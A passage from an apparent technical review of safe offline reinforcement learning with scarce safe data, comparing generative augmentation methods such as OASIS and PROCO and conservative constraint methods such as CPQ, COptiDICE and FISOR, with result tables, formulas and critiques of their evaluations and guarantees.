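| BallCircle | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.49 / 1.39 | 0.73 / 1.36 | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.70 / 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.60 / 1.77 | 0.71 / 2.39 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.01 / 3.31 | 0.17 / 1.08 | 0.49 / 0.02 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

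OASIS was the only method with an average cost within the limit on all six tasks. It trains BCQ-Lag on generated data, so comparing it with BCQ-Lag trained on the original data isolates the effect of the generated data. The generated data made BCQ-Lag safe on BallCircle and CarCircle and reduced its reward by only 0.06 and 0.03, respectively.

Reward fell much more on DroneRun, from 0.76 to 0.13. No other method was safe on this dataset, but a safe policy can earn more on this task. GAS earned 0.60 on the full DroneRun dataset and stayed well within similar limits. Either the tempting dataset lacks the behaviour needed to earn more safely, or OASIS failed to recover it.

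Yao and colleagues conclude that only OASIS learned policies that were both safe and rewarding, but on CarRun other methods were also safe and earned more reward. CDT earned 0.96, compared with 0.85 for OASIS, and COptiDICE and BCQ-Lag with autoencoder data earned slightly more than OASIS.

On some tasks, OASIS's average cost was within the safety limit even though at least one of its policies exceeded it. On CarCircle, the standard deviation of the normalised cost across the three runs was 0.59, so at least one policy must have had a cost above 1.2. On DroneRun, the standard deviation was 0.54, so at least one policy must also have exceeded the limit.

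The comparison also leaves out BC-Safe. A tempting dataset still contains some safe trajectories, and cloning them might have given a safe policy with much less computation. Yao and colleagues plot the returns and costs of these datasets but do not state what fraction of the trajectories are safe, so it is hard to judge how many safe trajectories OASIS needs.

Another test varied the amount of generated data for BallCircle. BCQ-Lag still learned a good policy when the generated dataset was less than 2% of the size of the original, or at most about 3,500 steps (115 segments). The methods trained on small random samples of the original data did much worse. However, the diffusion model had learned from the whole original dataset, so the test doesn't show that OASIS can work with few recordings.

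Changing the number of denoising steps to 10 or 40 barely affected reward on BallRun and BallCircle, which Yao and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. Every average cost stayed within the limit, but the costs varied without a clear pattern. On BallRun, the normalised cost was 0.16 with 10 steps, 0.79 with 20 and 0.00 with 40. On BallCircle, it reached 0.99 with 40 steps, just under the limit.

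### The autoencoder baseline and the extra computation

Yao and colleagues tested whether a simpler generator would be enough by training a conditional variational autoencoder on the same data and giving it the same targets. This model compresses a segment into a short code and learns to rebuild the segment from the code and the targets. BCQ-Lag trained on the autoencoder's output was safe only on CarRun.

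The autoencoder's output closely resembled the original data and hardly changed when the targets changed, so BCQ-Lag received many of the same unsafe examples as before. Synthetic data help here only if the generator can depart from the typical recorded behaviour.

OASIS also takes almost four times as long to train as BCQ-Lag alone. On a server with two RTX A6000 graphics cards, Yao and colleagues needed about four hours to train the generator and another hour and a half to train BCQ-Lag. For a new cost limit, a user could keep the generator but would have to generate a new dataset and retrain BCQ-Lag.

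The finished policy doesn't need the diffusion model, so the extra work doesn't slow it down. By contrast, Chen and colleagues report that SDGD, which plans with diffusion while the policy runs, adapts to a new limit without retraining but makes only 2.1 decisions per second on an A6000 card.

### Generative and augmentation methods since OASIS

Some recent methods add training examples without generating new states. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure much like CDT's relabelling. It gives new targets to the closest safe trajectory on the Pareto frontier, where no other trajectory has both a higher return and a lower cost. Its test tasks come from standard simulators such as Safety-Gymnasium.

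The segment labels in GAS have a similar limitation. A 200-step trajectory has 20,100 segments, so the number of return and cost labels grows a hundredfold, but the labels add no new states or actions. Liu and colleagues tested GAS on standard DSRL data without removing safe trajectories to make them scarce.

SDGD uses the new states it generates as plans, not as training data. Chen and colleagues argue that generating a segment all at once avoids the errors that build up when a model predicts one step after another, and SDGD had smaller errors in their diagnostic test. They also changed the cost limit from 1 to 3 to 10 within an episode, and SDGD stayed below it each time.

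Their tests did not deliberately vary how many safe trajectories were available. The closest they come to testing scarcity is on BallRun, BallCircle and CarCircle, where SDGD was safe at κ = 10. TREBI, an earlier diffusion planner that steers with a cost predictor, was unsafe on all three, with normalised costs between 1.29 and 2.11. But FISOR was also safe on all three, so SDGD's approach is not the only one that works on these datasets.

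Methods from ordinary offline learning offer other ways to stitch trajectories, but without a cost limit. *BiTrajDiff* (2025) generates both a past and a future for a chosen state and joins them there. For example, given a car approaching a bend slowly, it could generate one way the car reached that speed and one way it might continue. This could connect the safe first half of one drive to the safe second half of another. A version for safe learning would also have to control the cost of both halves.

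Guiding a generator only towards high reward would be risky with tempting data. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns medical treatment, notes that earlier unguided generators can produce poor or irrelevant data that harm the policy. One remedy it describes, GTA, guides a diffusion model towards higher returns than those in the data. In a tempting dataset, the highest returns come from unsafe behaviour, so this guidance would probably produce more of it.

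Simple geometric changes can also introduce hidden violations. In *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation*, Gao, Zhao and Liu (2026) create new steps by interpolating between recorded ones. Their bound on the resulting error grows with the distance between the original and the new step, so they interpolate only between neighbouring states. They interpolate rewards in the same way. If costs were also interpolated, the midpoint between a car passing an obstacle on the left and one passing it on the right would get a cost of zero, although a car there would hit the obstacle.

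Schmähling, Burkhardt and Windisch (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, look for shortcuts in positioning tasks, where a machine must move an object to an exact position. If each action a changes the position s to s + Wa for a fixed matrix W, then one action equal to the sum of several recorded actions reaches the same position directly. When movement is less regular, the shortcut is guaranteed to help only if the gain in value outweighs the possible placement error. Reward in these tasks depends only on the distance to the target. Under a safety constraint, a recorded detour might have avoided an obstacle that the shortcut would hit.

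### Generating violations when they are rare

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the reverse problem, in which the data contain few or no violations. Its method, PROCO, generates unsafe examples so that the learner can recognise danger.

The main difficulty is states that are still safe but inevitably lead to a violation. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed, but no action can prevent a crash. If an operator stopped the recording at that moment, the data would show no sign of the danger.

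PROCO first trains an *ensemble dynamics model*, a group of neural networks that each predict the next state from the current state and action. It also prompts a large language model to write a cost function from a description of the task and its safety rule. The prompt calls for a function stricter than the rule, so that the function also flags states close to a violation.

The program then tests the cost function on up to 100 recorded unsafe steps, and the function must flag all of them. The share of safe steps that the function flags must also fall within a chosen range. If the function fails either check, the program returns the results to the language model and prompts it for another version.

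Next, PROCO simulates short *rollouts*. Starting from recorded states, it lets the current policy act in the dynamics model for a few steps and adds noise to the actions for variety. It keeps only the rollouts that contain a violation and uses them to train a value function for safety:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)h(s) + \gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}$$

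The label h(s) is positive if the state s breaks the rule, and zero or negative otherwise. $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of next states the ensemble predicts. The formula takes the worst of those predictions but assumes the policy then chooses the safest action. If the value is positive for every action in a state, PROCO treats a violation from that state as unavoidable.

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing the unsafe data. They added it to three existing methods: FISOR; CAPS, which switches between policies; and LSPC, which restricts the policy to a learned set of safe behaviours. The aim was zero cost, but they counted an average cost of up to 10 as safe:

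| Method | Safe tasks, without → with PROCO | Average reward | Average normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 10.70 → 0.60 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 4.96 → 0.69 |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 6.99 → 1.44 |

PROCO made all three methods much safer but cut their average reward by half or more. Plain behaviour cloning on the same data was unsafe on all 17 tasks, with an average normalised cost of 4.44, so a dataset evidently still contains behaviour that leads to violations after the violations themselves are removed.

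Safety became much worse when Xue and colleagues left out the dynamics model and only relabelled the recorded data. Longer rollouts made little difference in the velocity tasks, where the dynamics model was fairly accurate, but reduced safety in the navigation tasks, where it was not. Using DeepSeek R1 as the language model produced less safe policies than using o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What could transfer to mostly unsafe data

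The dynamics model is the most promising part of PROCO for datasets with few safe trajectories. A car obeys the same physics in safe and unsafe drives, so a model can learn how the car responds to steering and braking even from a mostly unsafe dataset. The model would be less reliable in states that appear only in the few safe drives.

With such a model, a learner could simulate many drives and keep those without a violation. Suppose 2% of 100,000 simulated drives are safe. The learner would keep these 2,000 drives, but if model errors made 1% of the unsafe drives look safe, it would also keep 980 unsafe ones, about a third of the selection.

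Errors of this kind are more dangerous here than in PROCO, where a falsely predicted violation makes the policy too cautious. Here, the policy learns to do something unsafe from a drive wrongly predicted to be safe. The learner could reduce this risk by keeping a drive only if every network in the ensemble predicts that it is safe.

If the model is accurate, a violation within a five-step rollout proves that a course of action is unsafe, but a rollout without one does not prove that it is safe, because the car may crash on the sixth step. Longer rollouts would give stronger evidence of safety, but prediction errors would have more time to build up.

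PROCO also excludes its simulated data from most of its training. The reward critic learns only from real data, and the policy imitates only real actions. When Xue and colleagues used all the simulated data to train every value function and the policy, safety remained high but reward fell considerably. Methods that generate safe behaviour for a policy to imitate cannot avoid this risk as easily, because the policy has to learn from the generated actions.

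The language model's cost function seems less useful when the dataset contains many violations, since the recorded costs already show what is unsafe. It could still help if nobody had labelled the costs, and the many unsafe examples would allow a more thorough check of the function.

Xue and colleagues also restored between 10% and 100% of the unsafe data. PROCO was much safer than FISOR when unsafe data were scarce. With all the unsafe data restored, PROCO was still safer but earned somewhat less reward. Its costs rose moderately as unsafe data were added, which Xue and colleagues attribute to the policy imitating unsafe actions. Generating more violations would not correct this bias toward unsafe actions in a mostly unsafe dataset.

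## Checking the quality of synthetic safe data

A generated trajectory can be physically impossible or carry the wrong cost label. A set of accurate trajectories can still be repetitive, or varied but no help in training the policy. Each fault needs its own test. Many of these tests rely on models trained on the same unbalanced data as the generator, so they tend to be least reliable for the rare safe behaviour.

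### Four measures of quality

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Is a generated step physically possible? | Put a simulator in the generated state, apply the generated action, and compare the result with the generated next state |
| Is the cost label right? | Compare the predicted cost with the simulator's cost |
| Do the data cover varied situations? | Find the distance from each generated state to the nearest real one, and the share of the real data's range that the generated data reach |
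| Do the data improve the policy? | Train the same learner on equal amounts of real and generated data, and compare the policies' normalised costs |

If a generator copied one safe drive a thousand times, the resulting data would pass the checks on physics and cost labels but fail the check on variety.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured physics and variety for a simulated running robot. Their method, LaMA-DT, generates four candidate trajectories from each starting point and keeps the one that its own model rates as most likely. They compared it with MTDIFF, a diffusion generator:

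| Generated data | Dynamics error | Distance to nearest real state | Valid coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTDIFF | 0.0107 | 0.455 | 102% |
| LaMA-DT, unfiltered | 0.0089 | 0.483 | 99% |
| LaMA-DT, filtered | 0.0031 | 0.438 | 109% |

The dynamics error is the average squared difference from the simulator's next state, after scaling each state variable to a standard deviation of 1. An error of 0.0031 means a typical difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. The distance to the nearest real state has no ideal value, since a very small distance suggests copying and a very large one suggests unrealistic states.

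Valid coverage is measured on a two-dimensional map of the states, divided into cells. It is the number of cells that contain physically valid generated steps, as a percentage of the number that contain real data. Zhao and colleagues interpret 109% as full coverage of the real data plus 9% new cells. But covering 90% of the real cells and adding 19% new ones would give the same score.

Checking one step at a time can miss errors that build up. If each generated step places a car 2 cm too far to the left, a 31-step segment ends 62 cm off course, which may be over the edge of the road. Replaying the whole sequence of actions would reveal the error.

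*ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test without a simulator. It compares the planned states with those that a learned dynamics model predicts from the planned actions. It also checks whether the car could get from one stitched segment to the next in time. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be a metre apart but take many steps to travel between, so the method learns a distance measured in steps and discards sequences that don't fit it.

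### When half the "safe" data are unsafe

Suppose 10% of 1,000 generated trajectories are safe and the cost model classifies 90% of each class correctly. It labels 90 of the 100 safe trajectories as safe, but also 90 of the 900 unsafe ones, so half of the trajectories it labels safe are unsafe.

In general, if p is the truly safe share, u the fraction of safe trajectories that the model recognises, and f the fraction of unsafe trajectories that it mistakes for safe, then

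$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{labelled safe}) = \frac{(1-p)f}{pu + (1-p)f}$$

The table gives this probability when the model is equally accurate for both classes:

| Truly safe share | 90% accurate | 99% accurate | 99.9% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84% | 33% | 5% |

The safe share here refers to the generated data, and a good generator can raise it well above the safe fraction of the recordings. If the generator doesn't, the cost model has to be extremely accurate. With 2% safe trajectories and u at 90%, the model must catch 99.8% of unsafe trajectories to keep the unsafe share of the selection to 10%.

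Overall accuracy can hide this problem, especially if the model predicts costs step by step. If a 1,000-step trajectory has 26 violations, a model that predicts no cost at any step is right on 97.4% of the steps, yet it labels every trajectory safe. Small errors in the same direction also add up over a trajectory. If a model underestimates cost by 0.05 per step, a 200-step trajectory with a true cost of 30 gets a predicted cost of 20, which is just within a limit of κ = 20.

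Xue and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by comparing PROCO's classification of states as safe or unsafe with that of a FISOR model trained on many additional unsafe examples. PROCO almost never classified a state as safe when the FISOR model classified it as unsafe. But the FISOR model can be wrong too. PROCO's data also contained few or no violations, so the result may not apply to mostly unsafe data.

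PROCO's check of its cost function against recorded unsafe steps would be too weak here. In a similar test on 100 unsafe trajectories, a model that misses 3% of unsafe trajectories would have about a 5% chance of passing. If only 2% of the generated trajectories were safe, about 60% of those the model labelled safe would actually be unsafe, even if it recognised every safe one. A mostly unsafe dataset has enough unsafe examples for a stricter test, but generated trajectories may contain situations that the recorded ones do not.

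### Checks that learn from the same data

In OASIS, the diffusion model, the inverse dynamics model and the cost model all learn from the same recordings. If only 20 of 1,000 drivers brake before a bend, all three models have few examples of slow cornering and may make related mistakes. For example, if those 20 drivers all had dry weather, the models might learn that slow cars never leave the road. The generator would then produce slow drives to meet a low cost target, and the cost model would label them safe in any weather. The predicted costs would match the requested costs even if slow cars do leave the road in the rain.

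Training several networks and keeping only the trajectories they agree on helps when the networks make different mistakes, but not when the data lead them all to make the same one.

Holding back some real safe trajectories for testing gives a more independent check, but there may be too few. If someone holds back five of the 20 and the model classifies all five correctly, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Those five trajectories also can't be used for training.

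Small datasets can also make learned dynamics models unreliable. Gao and colleagues tested MOBILE, which trains partly on such a model's predictions, on 1%, 2% and 4% of two standard datasets. It performed very poorly with little data, which they attribute to overfitting. The problem may be milder in a large dataset with few safe trajectories, since the model can also learn physics from the unsafe ones.

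### How well OASIS followed its targets

Yao and colleagues used OASIS to generate data for different reward and cost targets, then plotted the data's average reward and cost. Both averages changed in line with the targets.

They also mapped the generated positions on CarCircle. The positions clustered inside the safety boundaries when the cost target was low and moved closer to the circle when the reward target was high. Cost on this task depends only on position, so the maps are evidence of safety independent of the learned cost model.

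The autoencoder's maps confirm that it responded little to its targets. Its map for a normalised cost target of 0.1 and a normalised reward target of 0.5 was almost the same as its map when both targets were 0.75. On DroneCircle, OASIS avoided the restricted area when given a low cost target, but the autoencoder did not.

Some segments can still be unsafe when the average cost matches the request. If the requested cost is 5, for example, half the segments could have no cost and the other half a cost of 10. Yao and colleagues also did not replay the generated actions in the simulator, so they tested those actions only indirectly, through the policies trained on them.

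Their data-size test on BallCircle comes closest to the fourth measure, the effect on the policy at equal data size. In that test, a very small generated dataset outperformed random samples of the original data. A random sample contains about the same share of unsafe trajectories as the full dataset, so the result shows that a better mix of data helps, but not that generating data works better than selecting it. A fairer comparison would use an equally small sample of the best safe trajectories.

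### What the OASIS guarantees assume

Yao and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits the distance between the generated data and the behaviour of π\*, the best policy within the cost limit:

$$D_{TV}(d_g, d^*) \le \tilde{O}\big(\varepsilon_{\text{score}}\sqrt{K}\big) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}/2} + C$$

$d_g$ is the distribution of states and actions in the generated data, and $d^*$ is the distribution under π\*. K is the number of denoising steps, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constant and logarithmic factors. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$ measures how much the generated states differ from those of π\*, and $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$ measures how much the inferred actions differ from those of π\*. C depends on K and on the states that π\* visits.

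The second bound limits how far the trained policy's discounted cost can exceed κ:

$$V_c^{\pi} - \kappa \le \frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\tilde{O}\big(\varepsilon_{\text{score}}\sqrt{K}\big) + C + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}/2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}/2}\Big)$$

The new term, $\varepsilon_{\text{reg}}$, measures how far the trained policy differs from the behaviour in the generated data. If $C_{\max}$ is 1 and γ is 0.99, an $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$ of only 0.02 allows a cost 20 above the limit.

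The constant C makes the bounds looser still. In the printed proof, it includes the term $L(\sqrt{n}+m)\sqrt{K}$, where n is the number of state variables, m measures the typical size of a state, K is the number of denoising steps, and L measures how sharply the gradient of the log-probability can change. BallCircle has n = 8, and OASIS uses K = 20. If the states are scaled to a variance of 1, L is at least 1, so this term is above 12 even before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant, while the distance being bounded can never exceed 1. The theorem therefore shows which errors matter but gives no useful numerical bound.

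The second proof also has a gap. It assumes that the trained policy is close to the generated behaviour on average over the generated states, but then treats the two as close on average over the states that π\* visits. The two averages could differ greatly if the generator rarely produces those states.

Both bounds assume that some pair of return and cost targets, y\*, makes the generator closely match the states of π\*. This may not hold when safe data are scarce. Suppose π\* passes a bend quickly and safely by braking early. Three recorded segments show this, but 30 others have the same return and cost because the driver was on a straight, empty road. A generator given those targets would mostly produce straight roads, because the targets don't distinguish the two kinds of driving. If no recorded driver passed the bend quickly and safely, the generator would have to extrapolate.

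The theorem allows for such failures because $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$ can be large, but it does not relate that error to the number of safe trajectories. It also describes data generated from a single pair of targets, while the experiments combined data from three cost targets.

### Filtering generated data

Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, filter out generated steps when their dynamics model's predictions seem uncertain. Their method, MoReBRAC, discards any step that fails one of three checks. An autoencoder tests whether the step resembles the recorded data. A sensitivity check changes the inputs slightly and measures how much the prediction changes. The third check, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the prediction three times with different parts of the network switched off.

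Removing the autoencoder from MoReBRAC reduced its average score by 61%, compared with 6% for removing dropout and 2% for removing the sensitivity check. On datasets from random policies, MoReBRAC scored 23.0, compared with 18.7 for ReBRAC, the learner it builds on. On expert data, it scored slightly lower than ReBRAC, 102.4 to 106.1.

The method may help less with scarce data than it did on random data, because Agand and Chen trained the dynamics model on combined random, medium and expert datasets. Someone with only a few safe trajectories would not have such broad data.

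A filter that favours typical data could also remove the rare safe behaviour. For example, if slow cornering makes up only 2% of the recorded steps, a filter that rejects everything less typical than 95% of those steps could reject all slow cornering. The remaining data would be more realistic on average but less safe.

*Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first removes generated trajectories that fit the dynamics poorly, then those with low predicted returns. If unsafe trajectories had higher returns than safe ones, the second step would favour them unless the method also filtered by cost.

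*FaST* (Campa, Das and Das, 2026) compares two ways to improve generated data using an estimate of each action's advantage. The first generates five times as many steps as needed and keeps the best 20%. The second proposes ten actions for each generated state and keeps the best one, which preserves the variety of states. Across 12 comparisons on medium-quality and mixed training data, the first method raised scores by 4.2 points over the real data, and the second raised them by 8.9.

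Both did badly on some datasets that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. With one learner, IQL, the results were:

| Task | Real data | Generated, no selection | Best 20% of steps | Best of ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 93.1 | 92.9 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Hopper | 79.9 | 101.5 | 48.9 | 44.2 |

Campa and colleagues blame the advantage estimate, which was trained on the same mixture and may have rated the mediocre policy's actions higher in some states. These tests did not involve safety costs, but a cost critic could make similar mistakes if trained on a mixture of data from a few careful drivers and many reckless ones.

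### Mixing real and generated data

Filtering affects how much generated data a learner can use. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with a running robot, adding unfiltered data raised the score by about 12 points, and filtering raised it by another 55. When only 1% to 10% of the real data was available, adding more generated data helped at first, but performance often levelled off or fell when the ratio of generated to real data reached 1.5. When at least half of the real data was available, the best ratio was usually about 0.5. Zhao and colleagues warn that too much generated data may amplify poor behaviour in the original dataset.

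Gao and colleagues trained on equal amounts of real data and data from their neighbour-based interpolation. With only 10% of the original recordings available, this raised the total score across 12 datasets from 530 to about 620, compared with 850 for the full recordings. Interpolating between randomly chosen steps instead lowered the score to 383. Agand and Chen used about 60% real data, 30% generated data and 10% steps with especially high or low rewards.

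Some learners do well when trained only on synthetic data. Campa and colleagues found that policies trained on a million generated steps performed about as well as those trained on the real dataset, even without selection. *DAWM* (2025) describes a diffusion generator that infers actions with an inverse dynamics model, and also reports performance close to that achieved with real data.

Adding real trajectories to the generated ones keeps what a learner learns consistent with the real physics, but it also reintroduces unsafe behaviour when most of the real data are unsafe. If 2% of the real trajectories and 90% of the generated ones are safe, an equal mix is 46% safe, and a mix with twice as many real trajectories as generated ones is about 31% safe. Using only the safe real trajectories would avoid this, but there may be few of them.

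LaMA-DT trains the policy with a marker showing whether each trajectory is real or generated, and sets the marker to "real" when the policy runs. If most of the real trajectories are unsafe, this setting could steer the policy back towards unsafe behavior.

### Quality at different safe fractions

No study appears to have measured how dynamics errors, cost-label errors or coverage change as the fraction of safe trajectories falls. Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of data and its general quality, but they measured return and task success, not safety costs. Xue and colleagues varied the amount of unsafe data and reported the resulting policies' rewards and costs, but not the accuracy of the generated data at each level.

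A direct test would replace safe trajectories with unsafe ones, for example until 50%, 10% and 2% of the trajectories are safe, while keeping the dataset's size and κ fixed. At each level, researchers could retrain the generator and the cost model, replay whole generated segments in the simulator, and count how many segments labelled safe exceed their cost target. They could also train BC-Safe on only the remaining real safe trajectories to see whether the generated data add anything.

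## Conservative constraint methods

An offline learner can be cautious by staying close to the recorded behaviour and by avoiding actions with a high predicted cost. These two aims conflict when the dataset is mostly unsafe, because staying close to the recorded behaviour pulls the policy towards unsafe actions. Conservative methods differ mainly in how they deal with this conflict.

### When the two kinds of caution conflict

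Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the obvious combination as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[Q_r(s,a)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[Q_c(s,a)]\le\kappa,\quad D(\pi,\beta)\le\xi$$

$Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the critics for reward and cost, D measures how far the policy π is from the behaviour policy β, and ξ is the maximum distance allowed. A policy may be unable to satisfy the cost and distance constraints at once.

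Suppose a policy must brake at a corner 95% of the time to stay within κ, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

| Share of recorded drivers who braked | Smallest ξ that allows 95% braking |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.49 |
| 5% | 2.65 |
| 1% | 4.18 |

With ξ = 1, the problem has a solution for balanced data but not for the other two datasets. Raising ξ to 2.65 allows enough braking when 5% of drivers braked, but it equally allows any other action that 5% of drivers took, including dangerous ones whose cost the critic underestimates.

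Discarding the unsafe data first would make the constraints compatible, but Xu and colleagues object that this also discards high-reward behaviour that a learner could have stitched into a safe policy.

The critics predict discounted cost, so an implementation must rescale the undiscounted limit κ before comparing the two. With γ = 0.99, 40 violations spread evenly over 1,000 steps have a discounted total of about 4, which would fall below an unscaled limit of 20.

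### Staying close under an adaptive penalty

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag put this combination into practice by adding a Lagrange multiplier to existing offline methods. BCQ trains a generative model of the recorded actions and lets the policy make only small changes to the model's suggestions. BEAR instead penalises the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones, which gives BEAR-Lag two multipliers:

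$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[Q_r] - \lambda_1\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_c]-\kappa\big) - \lambda_2\big(D(\pi,\beta)-\xi\big)$$

If the policy brakes more often than the recorded drivers, λ₂ rises and pushes it back toward their behavior, which then makes λ₁ rise. Xu and colleagues observed the two multipliers rising in turn until the reward had little influence on the policy. BCQ-Lag did better, but its results also fluctuated during training. Half of the data in these tests came from a safe policy, so the conflict can arise even when unsafe data is not the majority.

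Both methods depend on cost estimates for the safe actions, and BCQ-Lag also needs its generative model to generate those actions. If few drivers in the dataset brake, for example, the model rarely generates braking. Having few safe trajectories therefore tends to lead to constraint violations, as it did on Yao and colleagues' tempting datasets.

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested BCQ-Lag on 26 DSRL tasks, with a cost limit of κ = 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and κ = 5 elsewhere. BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on every task, with normalised costs from 1.33 to 57.06.

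### Treating unfamiliar actions as costly

CPQ, the method that Xu and colleagues proposed instead, drops the explicit distance constraint. It trains the cost critic by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big(Q_c(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}[Q_c(s,a)]$$

The first term is the usual prediction error. The second term raises the estimated cost of actions from ν, a distribution of unfamiliar actions. CPQ finds these actions by training an autoencoder on the recorded actions and flagging any action of the current policy that gets an unusual code. The weight α grows until the flagged actions have an estimated cost of about 1.5κ.

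CPQ then blocks reward from flowing back through actions that look too costly:

$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{1}(Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa)\,Q_r(s',a')\big]$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the predicted cost is within κ and 0 otherwise. A fast route that leads to an action with predicted cost above κ therefore gets no credit for reward after that action. The policy maximises $Q_r$ with the same indicator applied.

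CPQ can in principle favour braking even if only 5% of drivers braked, provided the autoencoder classifies braking as in-distribution and the cost critic estimates its cost to be below κ. Both the classification and the cost estimate depend on the few safe examples.

According to a theorem by Xu and colleagues, if the autoencoder flags braking by mistake, training adds (α/2)·ν(a|s)/β(a|s) to its estimated cost, ignoring later steps. If ν puts all its probability on the flagged action, the increase is α for an action that half the drivers took and 10α for one that 5% took. The rarest actions therefore get the largest increase, whether or not they are safe. In some tests, Xu and colleagues found costs below the limit and attributed this to false flags.

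If the indicator blocks every action in a state, they all have a value of zero, and the policy has no reason to choose the least dangerous. Using zero as a pessimistic value also relies on Xu and colleagues' assumption that returns are positive. In the Circle tasks, a robot that circles in the wrong direction earns negative reward, so a blocked action could have a higher value than a permitted one.

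Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three walking and running robots, with motor torque as the cost and κ = 30. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag. It did much worse on DSRL. Zheng and colleagues found it safe on 13 of 26 tasks, but its reward on those 13 was never above 0.08. On 11 of the other 13, its cost was more than four times the limit. CPQ can evidently fail either by blocking almost every useful action or by missing the dangerous ones.

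### Correcting the distribution of states and actions

COptiDICE avoids training a separate policy and critic against each other. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, look directly for the best distribution of states and actions, d:

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{d}[r(s,a)] - \alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_d[c(s,a)]\le\kappa$$

The solution must also satisfy the flow condition, so that some policy could produce it. $d^D$ is the distribution in the data, $D_f$ measures the difference between the solution and $d^D$, and κ here is a limit on the average cost per step. Without the cost limit, this is the problem behind OptiDICE, an earlier reward-only method that *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives.

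The solution gives each recorded step a density ratio w = d/$d^D$:

$$w(s,a) = \max\Big\{0,\ (f')^{-1}\Big(\frac{e(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big\},\qquad e(s,a) = r - \lambda c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] - v(s)$$

Here v acts as a value function and λ is the multiplier on cost, so e is the step's advantage after subtracting λ times its cost. If f(x) = (x − 1)²/2 and α = 1, a step with an advantage of 2 gets a weight of 3, and a step with an advantage of −1.5 gets a weight of zero. A larger α brings every weight closer to 1, which keeps more of the recorded behaviour, including the unsafe part.

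Lee and colleagues found that constraining the estimated cost alone led to violations of the cost limit, so they constrain an upper bound on it. The bound is the highest cost the policy would have if the data were slightly different, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and altered data limited to a constant ε.

The bound becomes more conservative as safe data become scarcer. Suppose the policy's estimated cost is 10 violations per 100 steps, ε is 0.0001, and the altered data can differ only in how often the policy's steps incur a cost. The bound is about 10.4 if the policy's steps make up the whole dataset and about 13.1 if they make up 2% of it.

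COptiDICE usually violates the safety limits, even though its upper bound should make it cautious. It was safe on only two of Zheng and colleagues' 26 tasks, and on four of 12 in Yang and colleagues' tests, which used the benchmark's usual, looser limits. Yang and colleagues blame inaccurate density ratios, while Zheng and colleagues suspect the way such methods learn from prediction errors. The upper bound takes the ratios as given, so it cannot correct them. Reweighting recorded events also cannot add a kind of crash that none of the few safe drivers experienced.

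### Limits on average cost and limits in every state

All the methods so far limit the average cost of an episode, so single drives can still exceed κ. A *state-wise* constraint instead requires

$$h(s_t)\le 0 \quad\text{at every step } t$$

where h, as in PROCO, is positive only in states that break the safety rule. A policy that always satisfies this constraint has no cost, so it also satisfies any average limit. The reverse does not hold.

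Zheng and colleagues explain why setting κ to zero is a poor way to turn an average limit into a state-wise one. Costs are never negative, so a perfectly safe state has an expected future cost of exactly zero, but a neural network's estimate will almost never be exactly zero. An implementation therefore needs an arbitrary small threshold, and slight estimation errors make many safe states look unsafe.

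A state-wise constraint also makes safe trajectories rarer. In the Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper velocity datasets, fewer than 3% of trajectories have zero cost. BC-Safe would have almost nothing to imitate under this constraint, so a state-wise method has to learn from the safe parts of unsafe trajectories.

### Separating recoverable states from unrecoverable ones

FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, replaces total cost with the worst violation still to come:

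$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t),\qquad s_0 = s$$

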